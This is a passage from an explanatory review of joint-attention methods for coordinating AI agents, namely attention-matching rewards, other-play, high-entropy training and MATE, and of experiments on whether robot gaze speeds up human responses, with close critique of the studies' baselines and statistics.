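- Independent PPO agents learn separately and have a memory but no attention mechanism.
- Attention agents have the full attention architecture but don't receive the matching reward.
- MADDPG agents train with a centralised critic, a network that sees what all the agents do and estimates how good the combination is. They act separately after training.

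Comparing the attention agents with the independent PPO agents shows what the architecture contributes, and comparing the agents that received the matching reward with the attention agents shows what the reward adds. The researchers couldn't test the reward without the architecture, because agents without attention have no maps to match.

| Game | With the attention architecture | With the matching reward as well |
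|---|---|---|
| Meetup | Higher scores than independent PPO | Faster learning and higher scores |
| ColorGather | Higher scores than independent PPO | No further improvement |
| StagHunt | Higher scores, but from berries only | Agents learned to catch stags |
| TaskList | Faster learning beside an expert than alone | Faster still |

A good part of the improvement comes from the architecture. The attention agents scored higher than the MADDPG agents even without the matching reward or a centralised critic. Comparing only the full method with MADDPG would have made gains from the better network look like effects of joint attention.

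The comparison with MADDPG may also be somewhat unfair. Lee and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own method but used the default settings for MADDPG, whose network had no memory or attention. The attention agents are a better baseline for judging the matching reward.

The clearest evidence for the reward comes from StagHunt, where only the agents with the matching reward learned to hunt stags. The attention agents didn't, although they had the same network. In the example maps, the attention agents focus on berries, while the agents with the matching reward focus on the stag and the area around it at the same time. This fits the exploration argument, but the maps come from agents that had already learned to hunt, and any agents catching a stag together would probably be attending to it. The maps therefore don't show that shared attention led the agents to discover hunting.

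In the Meetup example, agents without the matching reward attend to several landmarks, while agents with it focus on each other and on the landmark where they are meeting. This fits the shared-attention explanation, but it also fits the possibility that the reward encourages agents to stay close.

In ColorGather, the agents attended mostly to their own surroundings whether or not they received the matching reward. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because collecting the wrong colour carries no penalty, so agents can do well by picking up whatever is nearest. The task also gives them less reason to look at the same thing, because although they need to agree on a colour, they should then go after different coins.

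Each learning curve is an average over five sets of agents. Five sets are enough to show a difference as large as whether agents ever learn to catch stags, but they measure the smaller gains less precisely.

### Changing the games after training

Lee and colleagues also tested the trained agents in altered versions of the games. They filled 10% of the open space with walls, changed the number of landmarks from three to one or five, and varied the number of coins and colours. In every version, the attention agents, with or without the matching reward, did at least as well as the independent PPO and MADDPG agents.

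The exception was a version of the game with only berries, where the agents with the matching reward did worse than the alternatives, which had learned to ignore stags and collect berries all along. In a version with only stags, the agents with the matching reward did much better, because only they had learned to catch stags. Both results mostly reflect what the agents had learned to do in the original game, so they are weak evidence about whether matching attention helps agents adapt.

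The loss without stags shows a drawback of the method. Agents that have learned to hunt together may be worse at working separately when there are no stags to hunt. Someone designing a kitchen robot would need to consider how often it will work with others and how often alone.

The tests on altered games used only the best set of agents from each method, over 30 episodes, so they don't show what a designer should expect from a single training run. Testing only the best set can hide unreliable training. Suppose one method produces five sets of agents that all score 10, while another produces four that score 2 and one that scores 12. The second method looks better when only the best sets are compared, even though its average score is 4.

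### Learning beside an expert

In TaskList, Lee and colleagues placed two novices in the same grid as an agent that had already learned the task. The novices with the attention architecture learned faster than they did alone, and faster still with the matching reward. The researchers mention earlier work in which ordinary reinforcement-learning agents struggled to learn from experts around them.

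Their explanation is that the reward guides novices towards the objects that matter. At first, a novice has no reason to treat the key differently from the ball or the box. When the expert attends to the key, the novice gets a slightly higher reward for attending to it too, so it can learn that the key matters long before it first completes the task.

This resembles a caregiver directing a child's attention, but the expert doesn't deliberately teach, and the novice can't see the expert's map. The novice receives only a number that depends on how well all the maps match. With three agents, that number covers three pairs, including the pair of novices. The novices could raise it by both attending to something useless, so the improvement suggests that the expert's influence outweighed this.

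The method also needs the expert's attention weights, which a person doesn't have. If Ruth were the expert, a robot would have to estimate where she was looking, and training on those estimates would sometimes reward it for attending to the wrong jar.

### Rewarding agents for affecting the same thing

Another way to avoid scattered effort is to reward agents for acting on the same part of the world, regardless of their attention maps. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a game called Push-2-Box. The game has two agents and two boxes, and a box barely moves unless both agents push it. The agents earn 100 points for getting either box to a wall and lose one point if they run out of time, so they have almost nothing to learn from until they succeed.

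The method estimates how much more something changes because of what the agents are doing together. Suppose a box moves one unit when both agents push, but only 0.1 units on average if either one acts at random. Each agent's contribution is then 0.9, and their joint influence on the box is 1.8. The reward for influencing something grows if the agents have recently been influencing it, so they get more reward if they keep pushing the same box. The method also gives more weight to things that rarely change, such as the boxes, than to things that change constantly, such as the agents' positions.

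Only the full method solved the game. Without the extra weight on things that rarely change, the agents spread their influence too widely, and without the growing reward for persistence, they didn't stay with one box. Another method also failed, even though it directed the agents' influence towards the boxes.

These failures suggest that partners may need to choose a useful target and stay with it, and the matching reward doesn't guarantee that they'll do either. But Park and colleagues didn't test Lee and colleagues' method, so it isn't clear how well that method would do in Push-2-Box.

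### What the agents know about each other

Lee and colleagues say that their mechanism isn't directly equivalent to human joint attention. It trains parallel attention, because the agents never receive each other's maps. They can see each other's positions, so one agent might learn to guess what the other is doing, but their maps can also match just because the agents respond to the same picture in the same way.

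That is easier because all the agents see the same complete picture, as Lee and colleagues point out in a workshop version of the paper. The formula compares the maps square by square, so each square must represent the same place for every agent. With two kitchen robots, the top left of one camera's picture might show the window and the top left of the other's might show the door. Identical maps would then mean the robots were attending to different things. A designer would have to convert both maps to a shared plan of the room first, or compare the weights on objects instead.

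Lee and colleagues expect the method to work better as teams grow, because more agents' maps should give a more reliable guide to what matters. But the same β would have a much stronger effect in a larger team, because the double sum contains six comparisons between different agents for a team of three and 90 for a team of ten. One agent attending to something odd would also lower everyone's reward. The researchers suggest comparing each map with the team's median map, or only with the most similar one, but leave this for future work.

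In the cooperative games, all the agents were tested with the partners they had trained with, so the results are self-play scores. None of the partners were human, although Lee and colleagues hoped to extend the method to people. Agents that train together can match their attention by adopting a convention. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the reward didn't help agents coordinate with partners from other training runs.

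## Using attention to coordinate with unfamiliar partners

Like the matching reward, ordinary self-play lets agents adopt conventions that fail with strangers. Two of the main remedies, other-play and high-entropy training, stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices, but neither helps two agents choose between options that are exactly alike. Benintendi and colleagues developed a method called MATE that lets them choose by showing each agent what its partner is attending to.

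### Why agents fail with strangers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine and score a perfect 1. Agents from separate runs usually settle on different levers, so they match only about one time in nine. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers can both single out, but agents in self-play never settle on it because it is worth slightly less during training.

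Something similar happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. One leading type of agent averaged 23.97 out of 25 with its training partners, but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

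Agents can fail with new partners because of unfamiliar situations as well as conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver dishes. It found that many agents failed because a new partner moved a little differently and led them into situations they had never met. The researchers collected such situations by pairing agents from different training runs, then started training episodes from them, although each agent still trained only in self-play. In one kitchen layout, this raised the average cross-play score from 59 to 140. A method that improves cross-play may therefore just be making agents more robust to unfamiliar situations.

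### Relabelling each agent's world

Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, makes arbitrary conventions useless during training. Before each episode, it randomly relabels the game for each agent separately. The relabelling can swap only things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the nine levers worth 1 point or the card colours in Hanabi. If it swaps levers 3 and 7 for an agent, that agent sees lever 7 labelled as "lever 3", and choosing "lever 3" pulls lever 7.

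An agent that always chooses "lever 3" now pulls any of the nine levers with equal probability, and so does its partner, so they match one time in nine even though they train together. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so agents that choose it score 0.9 every time, and training favours it.

In symbols, self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected score when two policies play together. Other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all the relabellings φ. Hu and colleagues prove that this average is the score two agents would get if each drew its own relabelling at random. Relabelling both agents in the same way changes nothing in the game, so

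J(π¹, φ₂(π²)) = J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ₂(π²))

If φ₂ is random, the combined relabelling φ₁φ₂ is equally likely to be any relabelling, whatever φ₁ is, so the two agents' relabellings are independent. The same is true of two agents from separate training runs that have learned the same strategy with different labels.

In Hanabi, other-play raised one type of agent's average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. A second type, which also learned to predict whether its cards were playable, improved from 17.65 to 22.07. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with their best other-play agent and with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

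The main drawback is that the designer has to list the interchangeable things in advance. This is easy for card colours but harder for a kitchen, where the list depends on the layout.

### Training agents to stay undecided

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a list by giving agents a large bonus for entropy, −Σ p ln p, where each p is the probability of an action. Entropy is highest when the agent chooses at random, so the bonus discourages it from committing to one of several equally good actions. After training, the agent takes its most probable action.

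Suppose two agents each choose among three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they earn 1. Self-play agents settle on the first or the second action, so they earn 2 with their training partners but average 0 with unfamiliar partners. The third action earns 1 with any partner. In Forkel and colleagues' tests, agents switched to the third action once the weight on the entropy bonus passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

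Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough weight, training always leads to the same policy, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. The proof covers only an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient continuously. They withdrew an extension of the proof to ordinary training, which takes noisy steps, after finding a mistake.

The method still works well in practice. In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 improved the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03. In other games, however, a bonus large enough to remove the conventions also prevents agents from learning a good strategy. In one such game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 8 points to show him the animal, or she can quit and collect 1. Showing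 it would earn them 2 points overall if Bob then named it correctly, but high-entropy agents quit because a partner who still guesses partly at random brings the expected score below 1.

### Five cards and no way to choose

Both methods work only if the game has an option that strangers can independently prefer, like the 0.9 lever. Benintendi and colleagues designed the Card Alignment Game to have no such option. Two agents see the same five cards. They point at cards for seven steps, then each privately chooses one. They earn 1 point if they choose the same card. An agent's ordinary observation contains only the cards and a signal indicating whether it is time to choose, so the agent can't see where its partner is pointing.

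Agents that treat all the cards alike match only one time in five, as the two strangers did before they could see each other's gaze. More training cannot improve this unless the agents develop a convention, which would fail with unfamiliar partners.

Agents that can see each other's choices may still fail to coordinate if they respond to those choices in incompatible ways. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) considers lever games in which the players see each other's first choice and then choose again. In one version, the best policies under other-play have one particular player switch levers after a mismatch. But which player switches is arbitrary, so if agents from separate runs meet, both may switch or neither may. They would do better to randomise, but other-play doesn't teach them to.

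### How MATE works

MATE, short for Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming, supplies both. It combines other-play with PPO and a network that produces attention maps in much the same way as Lee and colleagues' agents do. Each training episode works like this:

1. The program draws a relabelling for each agent, as in other-play. Each agent starts with a uniform map in place of its partner's.
2. At each step, an agent receives its own relabelled picture, with its partner's attention map from the previous step added as an extra layer.
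3. The agent chooses an action and produces a new map, which its partner receives at the next step.
4. After the episode, the program undoes the relabellings so that both agents' maps refer to the real layout. It adds up each map's weights over the squares that each object covers, which gives every object a share of the agent's attention.
5. For each step, the program finds the object with the largest share of the partner's attention. It uses this sequence of objects to build a target for the agent's attention.
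6. Training adjusts the network to earn more reward and to bring the agent's attention closer to the target.

The second step needs a translation because the two agents see different arrangements. Suppose the cards on the table are A, B, C, D and E. Alice sees them in the order B, A, C, D, E, and Bob sees them in the order E, D, C, B, A. Alice puts 0.6 of her attention on the first card in her picture. If Bob received her map unchanged, it would show her attention on E. The program first undoes Alice's relabelling to identify the card as B, then applies Bob's relabelling to put the 0.6 on the fourth card in his picture.

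To build the target, the program gives each object a weight of η^δ. Here δ is the number of steps until the partner next attends mainly to that object, and η is a discount, set to 0.9 in the card game. An object the partner never attends to again gets a weight of zero. The program then rescales the weights to sum to one.

For example, suppose Alice's main focus is card B at this step and the next, and card D from then on. For B, δ is 0 and the weight is 1. For D, δ is 2 and the weight is 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing both by 1.81 gives the target for Bob's attention:

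| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Target | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

Two steps later, the whole target is on D. Bob therefore learns to attend to what Alice is attending to now and, slightly less, to what she will attend to soon.

The loss measures how far the agents' attention is from these targets:

L = −(1/2T) Σᵢ Σₜ Σₑ qₜʲ(e) ln pₜⁱ(e)

Here pₜⁱ(e) is the share of agent i's attention on object e at step t, qₜʲ(e) is the target from its partner j, and T is the number of steps. In the example, if Bob has 0.5 of his attention on B and 0.3 on D, that step contributes −(0.55 ln 0.5 + 0.45 ln 0.3), or about 0.92, before averaging. If he has only 0.05 on each, it contributes about 3.0. The value is lowest, at about 0.69, when his attention matches the target exactly.

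This loss adjusts the attention maps directly, whereas the matching reward changes attention only through the agents' actions. It also requires more from the designer, because the fourth step needs an object detector that recognizes the things that matter for the task, such as cards, apples or ingredients. The agents don't need the detector after training. If the designer of a kitchen robot left tea towels off the list, the robot would never learn from this loss to follow Ruth's attention to a towel beside a lit burner.

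### Results with strangers

In the Card Alignment Game, MATE agents chose the same card 87.2% of the time with their training partners and 82.3% of the time with agents from other runs. Other-play agents matched at the chance rate of 20% in both cases. Ordinary PPO agents and agents with Lee and colleagues' reward matched every time with their training partners but only at the chance rate with agents from other runs. Benintendi and colleagues varied the weight of that reward over a thousandfold range and got the same result. High-entropy training also did no better than chance with unfamiliar partners at any weight they tried.

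None of the other agents had any way to find out what a stranger was doing, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. MATE's own score is more useful because it shows that agents from separate runs can learn compatible ways of using each other's maps, although not very efficient ones. The coin policy would reach almost 99% after six exchanges. The drop of about five percentage points with strangers suggests that MATE agents pick up a few habits specific to their training partners.

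Level-Based Foraging is a harder test. Two agents have 50 steps, half the usual number, to collect eight apples on a 12 × 12 grid, and they can collect an apple only by loading it together. MATE agents scored 0.446 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.229 for ordinary PPO agents, a difference of about three standard errors. In the example maps, MATE agents converge on the same apple, while other-play agents each attend to the area around themselves.

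But the MATE agents also did better with familiar partners, scoring 0.460 to the ordinary agents' 0.356. This gain accounts for about half of their advantage with strangers. Sharing attention could explain the gain, because even familiar partners have to choose an apple. Or the loss may teach agents which parts of the picture are apples, which would help any agent that learns from images.

Removing the loss would help separate these explanations, but Benintendi and colleagues report such tests only for the card game. They gave the loss a weight of 0.0001, the smallest they tried, in both Level-Based Foraging and OvercookedV2, compared with 0.25 in the card game. These weights aren't directly comparable because the games' rewards are on different scales. Still, a weight of zero would be worth testing in Level-Based Foraging and OvercookedV2, since the smallest weight tested worked best there.

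### What overlapping error bars mean

In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' revised version of Overcooked, agents see only part of the kitchen and may have different information. Benintendi and colleagues used the Demo Cook Simple layout, where only one agent can see the recipe. Its partner has to infer the dish from the ingredients that the first agent carries and puts in the pot.

The table gives the average cross-play scores. The figure after each ± is the standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new training runs. The last column gives MATE's lead and the standard error of that lead, calculated from the two scores.

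| Method | Cross-play score | MATE's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 104.2 ± 17.8 | 28.0 ± 18.1 |
| Other-play | 116.8 ± 10.9 | 15.4 ± 11.3 |
| High-entropy training | 125.3 ± 14.4 | 6.9 ± 14.7 |
| MATE | 132.2 ± 3.0 | |

MATE has the highest average, but the experiment is too small to establish that it is the best method. Its error bar (129.2 to 135.2) lies entirely inside the one for high-entropy training (110.9 to 139.7). With 12 training runs per method, and so only six separate pairs, a lead has to be about 2.5 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. MATE's lead over high-entropy training is about half its standard error. The data are compatible with MATE being anything from about 30 points worse to about 44 points better.

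The error bars for MATE and other-play don't quite overlap, but the lead is only about 1.4 times its standard error, which isn't enough to establish a real difference.

The evidence that MATE is more consistent is stronger. Its standard error is about a quarter of other-play's and a fifth of high-entropy training's, so its scores varied much less from pair to pair. For someone whose robot works with a new partner every day, this could matter more than a few extra points on average. But a test of six pairs could easily miss an occasional failure.

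The error bars are wide partly because Benintendi and colleagues used each agent in only one cross-play pair, as Forkel and colleagues recommend. Twelve agents can form 66 pairs, and many researchers count every pair as separate evidence. One bad agent then affects 11 of those pairs, so the standard error can be misleading.

Details of the set-up may matter more than the choice between these methods. In the same layout, Gessler and colleagues had reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play, 70 points below the figure in the table. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the higher score to centring each agent's view on itself, which makes it harder to form conventions about fixed places in the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues' own agents improved from 36 to 112 when trained from a wider range of starting situations, without sharing attention.

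The layout also gives MATE little opportunity to help. Agents receive only the part of their partner's map that covers squares they can also see, because the rest could reveal the recipe. Their fields of view overlapped in about 262 of the 400 steps, and in those steps they shared an average of 11 squares out of 50.

### Programs that coordinate without sharing attention

Other agents have since done much better in this layout without attention maps. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked large language models to write programs that play the game. The models had two hours to test and revise each program. They could test it only in self-play, but were told it would have to work with programs written separately. Programs by four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged between 174 and 197 in cross-play.

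These scores aren't directly comparable with MATE's 132.2 because the programs received a coded description of the kitchen instead of an image, and the models had general knowledge from earlier training. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the benchmark's layouts, so it probably hadn't just memorised a solution. But the results show that strangers can do well in this layout without seeing each other's attention. In one program, the agent that can't see the recipe checks which ingredient is already in the pot and fetches more of it.

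In other layouts, the answer is harder to infer from the pot, and some of the programs learn a signal during the game. One sender puts down a marker and watches which ingredient the cook adds. It uses the marker again if the cook chooses correctly and tries another if the cook does nothing. Like Huang and Thomaz's robot, it checks whether its signal worked. In the simpler of two such layouts, the four models' programs averaged 155 to 172 with strangers, while Gessler and colleagues' other-play agents averaged −3.

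None of this would help in the Card Alignment Game without a new source of information, because there is no pot to look at and the partner's pointing is hidden. A program with access to the partner's map could presumably follow the coin policy, which needs no training.

### Attention or an ordinary message

The sceptical interpretation of MATE's success in the card game is that two agents with a channel between them beat agents without one. Benintendi and colleagues tested what each part of the method contributes by removing one part at a time:

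- Without other-play, the agents matched every time in self-play but only at the chance rate with strangers. They had gone back to using conventions.
- Without the partner's map, they did no better than other-play agents.
- Without the loss, they also did no better than chance, even though they still received each other's maps.

All three parts are therefore necessary in this game. The last result is most relevant to the sceptic, because it shows that adding a channel to other-play isn't enough. Benintendi and colleagues conclude that a partner can't use attention unless training ties it to objects.

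The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the loss both ties attention to objects and trains each agent to follow its partner, and removing it removes both effects. In a game where the cards are the only things worth attending to, learning to follow the partner may well matter more than tying attention to objects. Training agents to follow each other's attention maps square by square, without the object detector, could test this.

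The channel without the loss was also weak. An agent's attention map is a by-product of choosing its own actions, and PPO gives the agent little incentive to make that map informative to others. Agents that could choose what to send, and that earned more reward when a message helped, might have learned to use the channel without an extra loss.

A better comparison would use the pointing already in the game. Researchers could show each agent which card its partner pointed at and train it to point where its partner will point next. If these agents matched as often as MATE agents, the benefit would come from exchanging choices and sharing a rule for responding to them. Attention maps would then be one convenient way to do this, though perhaps not the best.

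The results make it likely that each agent's focus influences the other's, as in joint attention but not parallel attention. The agents' maps become more alike over an episode, and agents that train without their partner's map don't coordinate. An agent could also learn that its partner has noticed its focus by watching the partner's map change in response, but nobody has tested whether MATE agents use this information. One test would be to take two trained agents, stop sending the first one's map to the second, and see whether the first behaves differently.

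### How unfamiliar the partners were

The strangers in these experiments had the same kind of network and the same training method, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether this similarity makes cross-play too easy. They trained other-play agents to play Yokai, a cooperative memory game, using 11 versions of the same method that differed in details such as the type of memory and the number of layers. The agents averaged 4.89 with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from other versions, so these details made no noticeable difference.

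This is reassuring for other-play, at least in one game. MATE agents may be more sensitive to such details because they use their partner's attention map directly. A different network might spread its attention more widely or shift it more slowly, and a partner that produces no map would leave MATE agents without the signal they depend on.

Good results between artificial agents may not carry over to people either. Chirra and colleagues paired high-entropy agents in two-player Hanabi with bots trained on records of human games. The high-entropy agents averaged a near-perfect 24.43 with each other but only 11.64 with the bots. Ordinary PPO agents did slightly better with the bots, averaging 13.60.

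Benintendi and colleagues did not test human partners. A robot using MATE with a person would have to use an estimate of the person's gaze in place of the partner's map. The person couldn't see the robot's map unless the robot turned its head or eyes towards whatever had the most weight.

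## Whether a robot's gaze makes people faster or more accurate

People tend to look where a robot turns its head or eyes, but this is useful only if it changes what they do next. Suppose the kitchen robot looks at a drawer before opening it. An eye tracker could show that Ruth looked at the drawer sooner than she otherwise would have, but not that she moved her leg out of the way sooner or that dinner was ready earlier.

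Several experiments have measured these later steps, using robots whose gaze was usually correct. Most of the gains were fractions of a second and seem to depend on people noticing the gaze and understanding what it means.

### Judging a sentence

Staudte and Crocker (2011), in *Investigating joint attention mechanisms through spoken human–robot interaction*, showed 48 people videos of a robot describing objects on a table. The robot had a camera on a motorised mount instead of a face. It turned the camera towards each object about a second before naming it, roughly as human speakers do with their eyes. One sentence was "The cylinder is taller than the pyramid that is pink". The table held a small pink pyramid and a large brown one, so listeners couldn't be certain which pyramid the robot meant until they heard the colour. Participants then pressed a button to say whether the sentence was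 true.

In some videos the camera turned to the pyramid that the robot was about to name, and in others it turned to the wrong one. In a neutral version, it only glanced down at the table and back up before the robot spoke. Timed from the start of the colour word, people's judgements were about 0.15 seconds faster with correct gaze than with neutral gaze, whether the sentence was true or false. With gaze at the wrong pyramid, their judgements were slower than with correct gaze by 0.34 seconds for true sentences and 0.20 seconds for false ones, but not reliably slower than with neutral gaze. People pressed the wrong button in only a few per cent of trials, so gaze could not have made them much more accurate.

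The task didn't require anyone to look at the robot. Correct gaze helped even in the true sentences, where the words "taller than" already favoured the small pyramid. The robot looked at the object it went on to name in only 55.5% of all trials, yet the effect persisted throughout the experiment. Staudte and Crocker take this as a sign that people follow a speaker's gaze automatically rather than deliberately.

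The gap in response time between correct and wrong gaze was larger on trials where listeners had looked where the robot was looking. Using a statistical model, Staudte and Crocker estimated the gap at about 0.56 seconds for true sentences and 0.35 for false ones on those trials, compared with 0.24 and 0.14 on the others. This suggests that following the robot's gaze changed people's speed. But listeners chose when to follow it, so the pattern could also arise if some of them were paying more attention to the robot.

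### Reaching for a cube

Understanding a sentence 0.15 seconds sooner may not change how people act. In *I reach faster when I see you look*, Boucher, Pattacini and colleagues (2012) measured physical action instead. They first had pairs of people sit on opposite sides of a table with nine lettered cubes on it. One partner heard a letter over headphones and said it aloud. The other, who alone could see the letters, found the cube and described its position so the first partner could pick it up. When the partner giving directions wore sunglasses, the first partner took 0.233 seconds longer to touch the cube, measured from the start of the directions.

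The researchers then had an iCub robot do the directing. Five people each played 30 rounds, 10 with each of three versions of the robot's behaviour. In one version, the robot moved its eyes and head to the cube before describing the position. In another, it did the same while wearing sunglasses, and in the third it kept its eyes and head still. To make its gaze more natural, the researchers usually had it look at a few other cubes first, as a person searching for the right letter would.

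On average, people lifted their hand before the robot had finished speaking when it moved its head, with or without sunglasses, and only after it had finished when its head was still. The sunglasses slowed people down in the first two rounds, but people then learned to rely on the robot's head movements. Boucher and colleagues report these averages only in a graph, but the difference between a moving and a still head was statistically reliable.

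The time from lifting the hand to touching the cube was about the same in all three versions. The robot's gaze therefore led people to start moving sooner but didn't make the movement itself faster. The similar times also suggest that people didn't often start towards the wrong cube and then correct themselves, although Boucher and colleagues don't report the number of errors.

The size of the head start depends partly on how the researchers programmed the robot. After directing its head and eyes towards the cube, the robot waited between half a second and a second before speaking, and people could use that pause. They would gain less time from a robot that spoke as soon as it had found the cube. The researchers also compared a robot that gave an early clue with one that gave none, so any other early clue might have worked just as well.

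### Fewer tries but no less time

Gaze hints affected speed and accuracy differently in a memory game. Mwangi, Barakova and colleagues (2018), in *Directing Attention Through Gaze Hints Improves Task Solving in Human–Humanoid Interaction*, laid out seven pairs of cards face down, all showing very similar pictures of black dogs. Players turned over two cards at a time until they had found every pair. Ten people played opposite NAO, a small humanoid robot with eyes that don't move, and ten played opposite a human. Each person played one game with hints and one without. In the game with hints, the tutor, whether robot or human, looked at the first card the player turned over, then at the player, then at the matching card. In the other game, the tutor only looked at the player.

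| Tutor | Tries with hints | Tries without | Time with hints | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 11.3 | 17.0 | 124 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Human | 16.2 | 19.0 | 118 seconds | 119 seconds |

With the robot's hints, players needed significantly fewer tries, by about a third, but the difference in time was not statistically significant because each try took longer. Dividing the average time by the average number of tries gives about 11 seconds per try with the hints and 8.5 without them. Mwangi and colleagues suggest that players waited for the robot to finish turning its head, even when they had some idea where the match was, and that they found the direction of its gaze hard to read. A player who read every hint correctly would have finished in seven tries, so players did not use much of the help available.

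The tutor had told players to expect help but not what kind, and most were waiting for it to speak. Six of the ten people with the robot noticed that it was giving hints. The other four saw its head move but thought it was following their game. One of these four had something like the feeling of joint attention ("I felt as if, we were both looking") but got no benefit from it.

Only two of the ten people with the human tutor noticed the hints. The human tutor's eye movements were easy to miss, while the robot had to turn its whole head and its motors made a noise, so this doesn't mean that robots are better at directing attention in general. The hints saved 5.7 tries with the robot and 2.8 with the human, but the difference between these savings wasn't statistically reliable.

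Whether fewer tries are an improvement depends on the purpose of the game. One player who had noticed the human tutor's hints admitted relying on them and said that without help "you are forced to remember". Mwangi and colleagues are interested in educational robots, and a robot that shows children where the cards are may improve their score while giving them less practice at remembering.

Gaze may be more useful when the robot gets something wrong. Staudte and Crocker describe a 2005 experiment in which Breazeal and colleagues had people instruct a robot called Leonardo to switch on buttons. People finished considerably faster when Leonardo also communicated through gaze, nods and other gestures, particularly after a misunderstanding, because they could detect and correct its errors. Huang and Thomaz found a similar benefit when people taught labels to the robot Simon. In both cases, the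 robot's behaviour showed people what it had or hadn't understood, rather than where to reach.

### Eyes on an industrial robot

Three experiments at the Technical University of Berlin provide the best evidence on how shifting people's attention relates to improving their performance. The experiments used Sawyer, an industrial robot arm with a screen mounted above it. Six coloured squares lay on a table in front of the robot, and the arm took six seconds to reach one of them. Participants sat opposite, predicted which square the arm was heading for, and tapped the same colour on a tablet. They spent the remaining time on a memory task that involved counting shapes, so a quicker prediction left more time for that task.

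The screen showed a pair of simple drawn eyes, a pair of arrows or nothing. The eyes and arrows turned towards the correct square one second before the arm began to move. Each experiment had 42 participants, 14 for each kind of screen, and all of them wore eye-tracking glasses. They did three blocks of trials. The cue was wrong on only two trials, both in the middle of the second block.

In the first experiment in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) didn't tell people what the eyes or arrows meant because they expected people to use these cues automatically. People who saw the eyes took 2.87 seconds on average to first look at the correct square, compared with 3.30 seconds for people who saw a blank screen. This difference was reliable in the first and third blocks. But people who saw the eyes weren't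 reliably faster at tapping the answer in any block, and they did no better on the memory task.

The results do not rule out an effect of the eyes on prediction. In the third block, people with the eyes answered 0.26 seconds sooner than people without cues. Because individuals varied so much, the data for that block are compatible with anything from about 0.1 seconds slower to about 0.6 seconds faster. The three groups had almost the same prediction times in the first two blocks, so any benefit was slow to appear.

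Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch offer several explanations for the lack of benefit. Of the 28 people who had eyes or arrows, 20 said they had never or only sometimes used them to predict the target. Some couldn't tell whether the eyes were pointing at the near row of squares or the far one. The cues also followed the arm for 0.6 seconds after it started moving, then returned to the target, which may have made them harder to read. Someone could therefore look at the correct square early but wait for the arm to confirm it before tapping.

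In the next two experiments in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) told participants that the cues showed where the arm would go. They also demonstrated the movements beforehand, exaggerated the difference between near and far squares, and kept the cue fixed on the target while the arm moved towards it. The second of the two experiments repeated the first exactly with new participants. The table gives average times in seconds from the start of a trial.

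| Experiment | Measure | Eyes | Arrows | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First look at the correct square | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.30 |
| 2025 | Correct prediction (third block only) | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.18 |
| 2026, original | First look at the correct square | 2.51 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 2026, original | Correct prediction | 3.71 | 4.08 | 4.36 |
| 2026, repeat | First look at the correct square | 2.48 | 2.59 | 3.04 |
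| 2026, repeat | Correct prediction | 3.58 | 3.80 | 4.15 |

This time the earlier look did lead to an earlier answer. Over the whole experiment, people who saw the robot's eyes predicted the target 0.65 seconds sooner than people without cues in the original and 0.57 seconds sooner in the repeat, or about 14 or 15%. Just before the false cues, the differences reached 0.89 and 0.72 seconds. In all six groups, the average prediction came between 1.1 and 1.2 seconds after the average first look. People who saw the eyes took about as long as everyone else to get from looking to tapping, so they answered earlier by about as much as they looked earlier.

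The instructions probably helped, but Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch changed several other things at the same time, so the improvement could also have come from the demonstration or from cues that were easier to read. An experiment that changed only the instructions would show whether they helped. That would be useful to know because a factory can explain a robot to its workers more easily than a shop can explain one to its customers.

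In the original 2026 experiment, 88% of selections were correct with the eyes, compared with 95% in each of the other groups. Some people shown the eyes may have answered too hastily, gaining speed but losing accuracy. In the repeat, accuracy with the eyes was 95%, about the same as in the other groups, and the saving in time was nearly as large, so haste can't be the whole explanation for the faster predictions.

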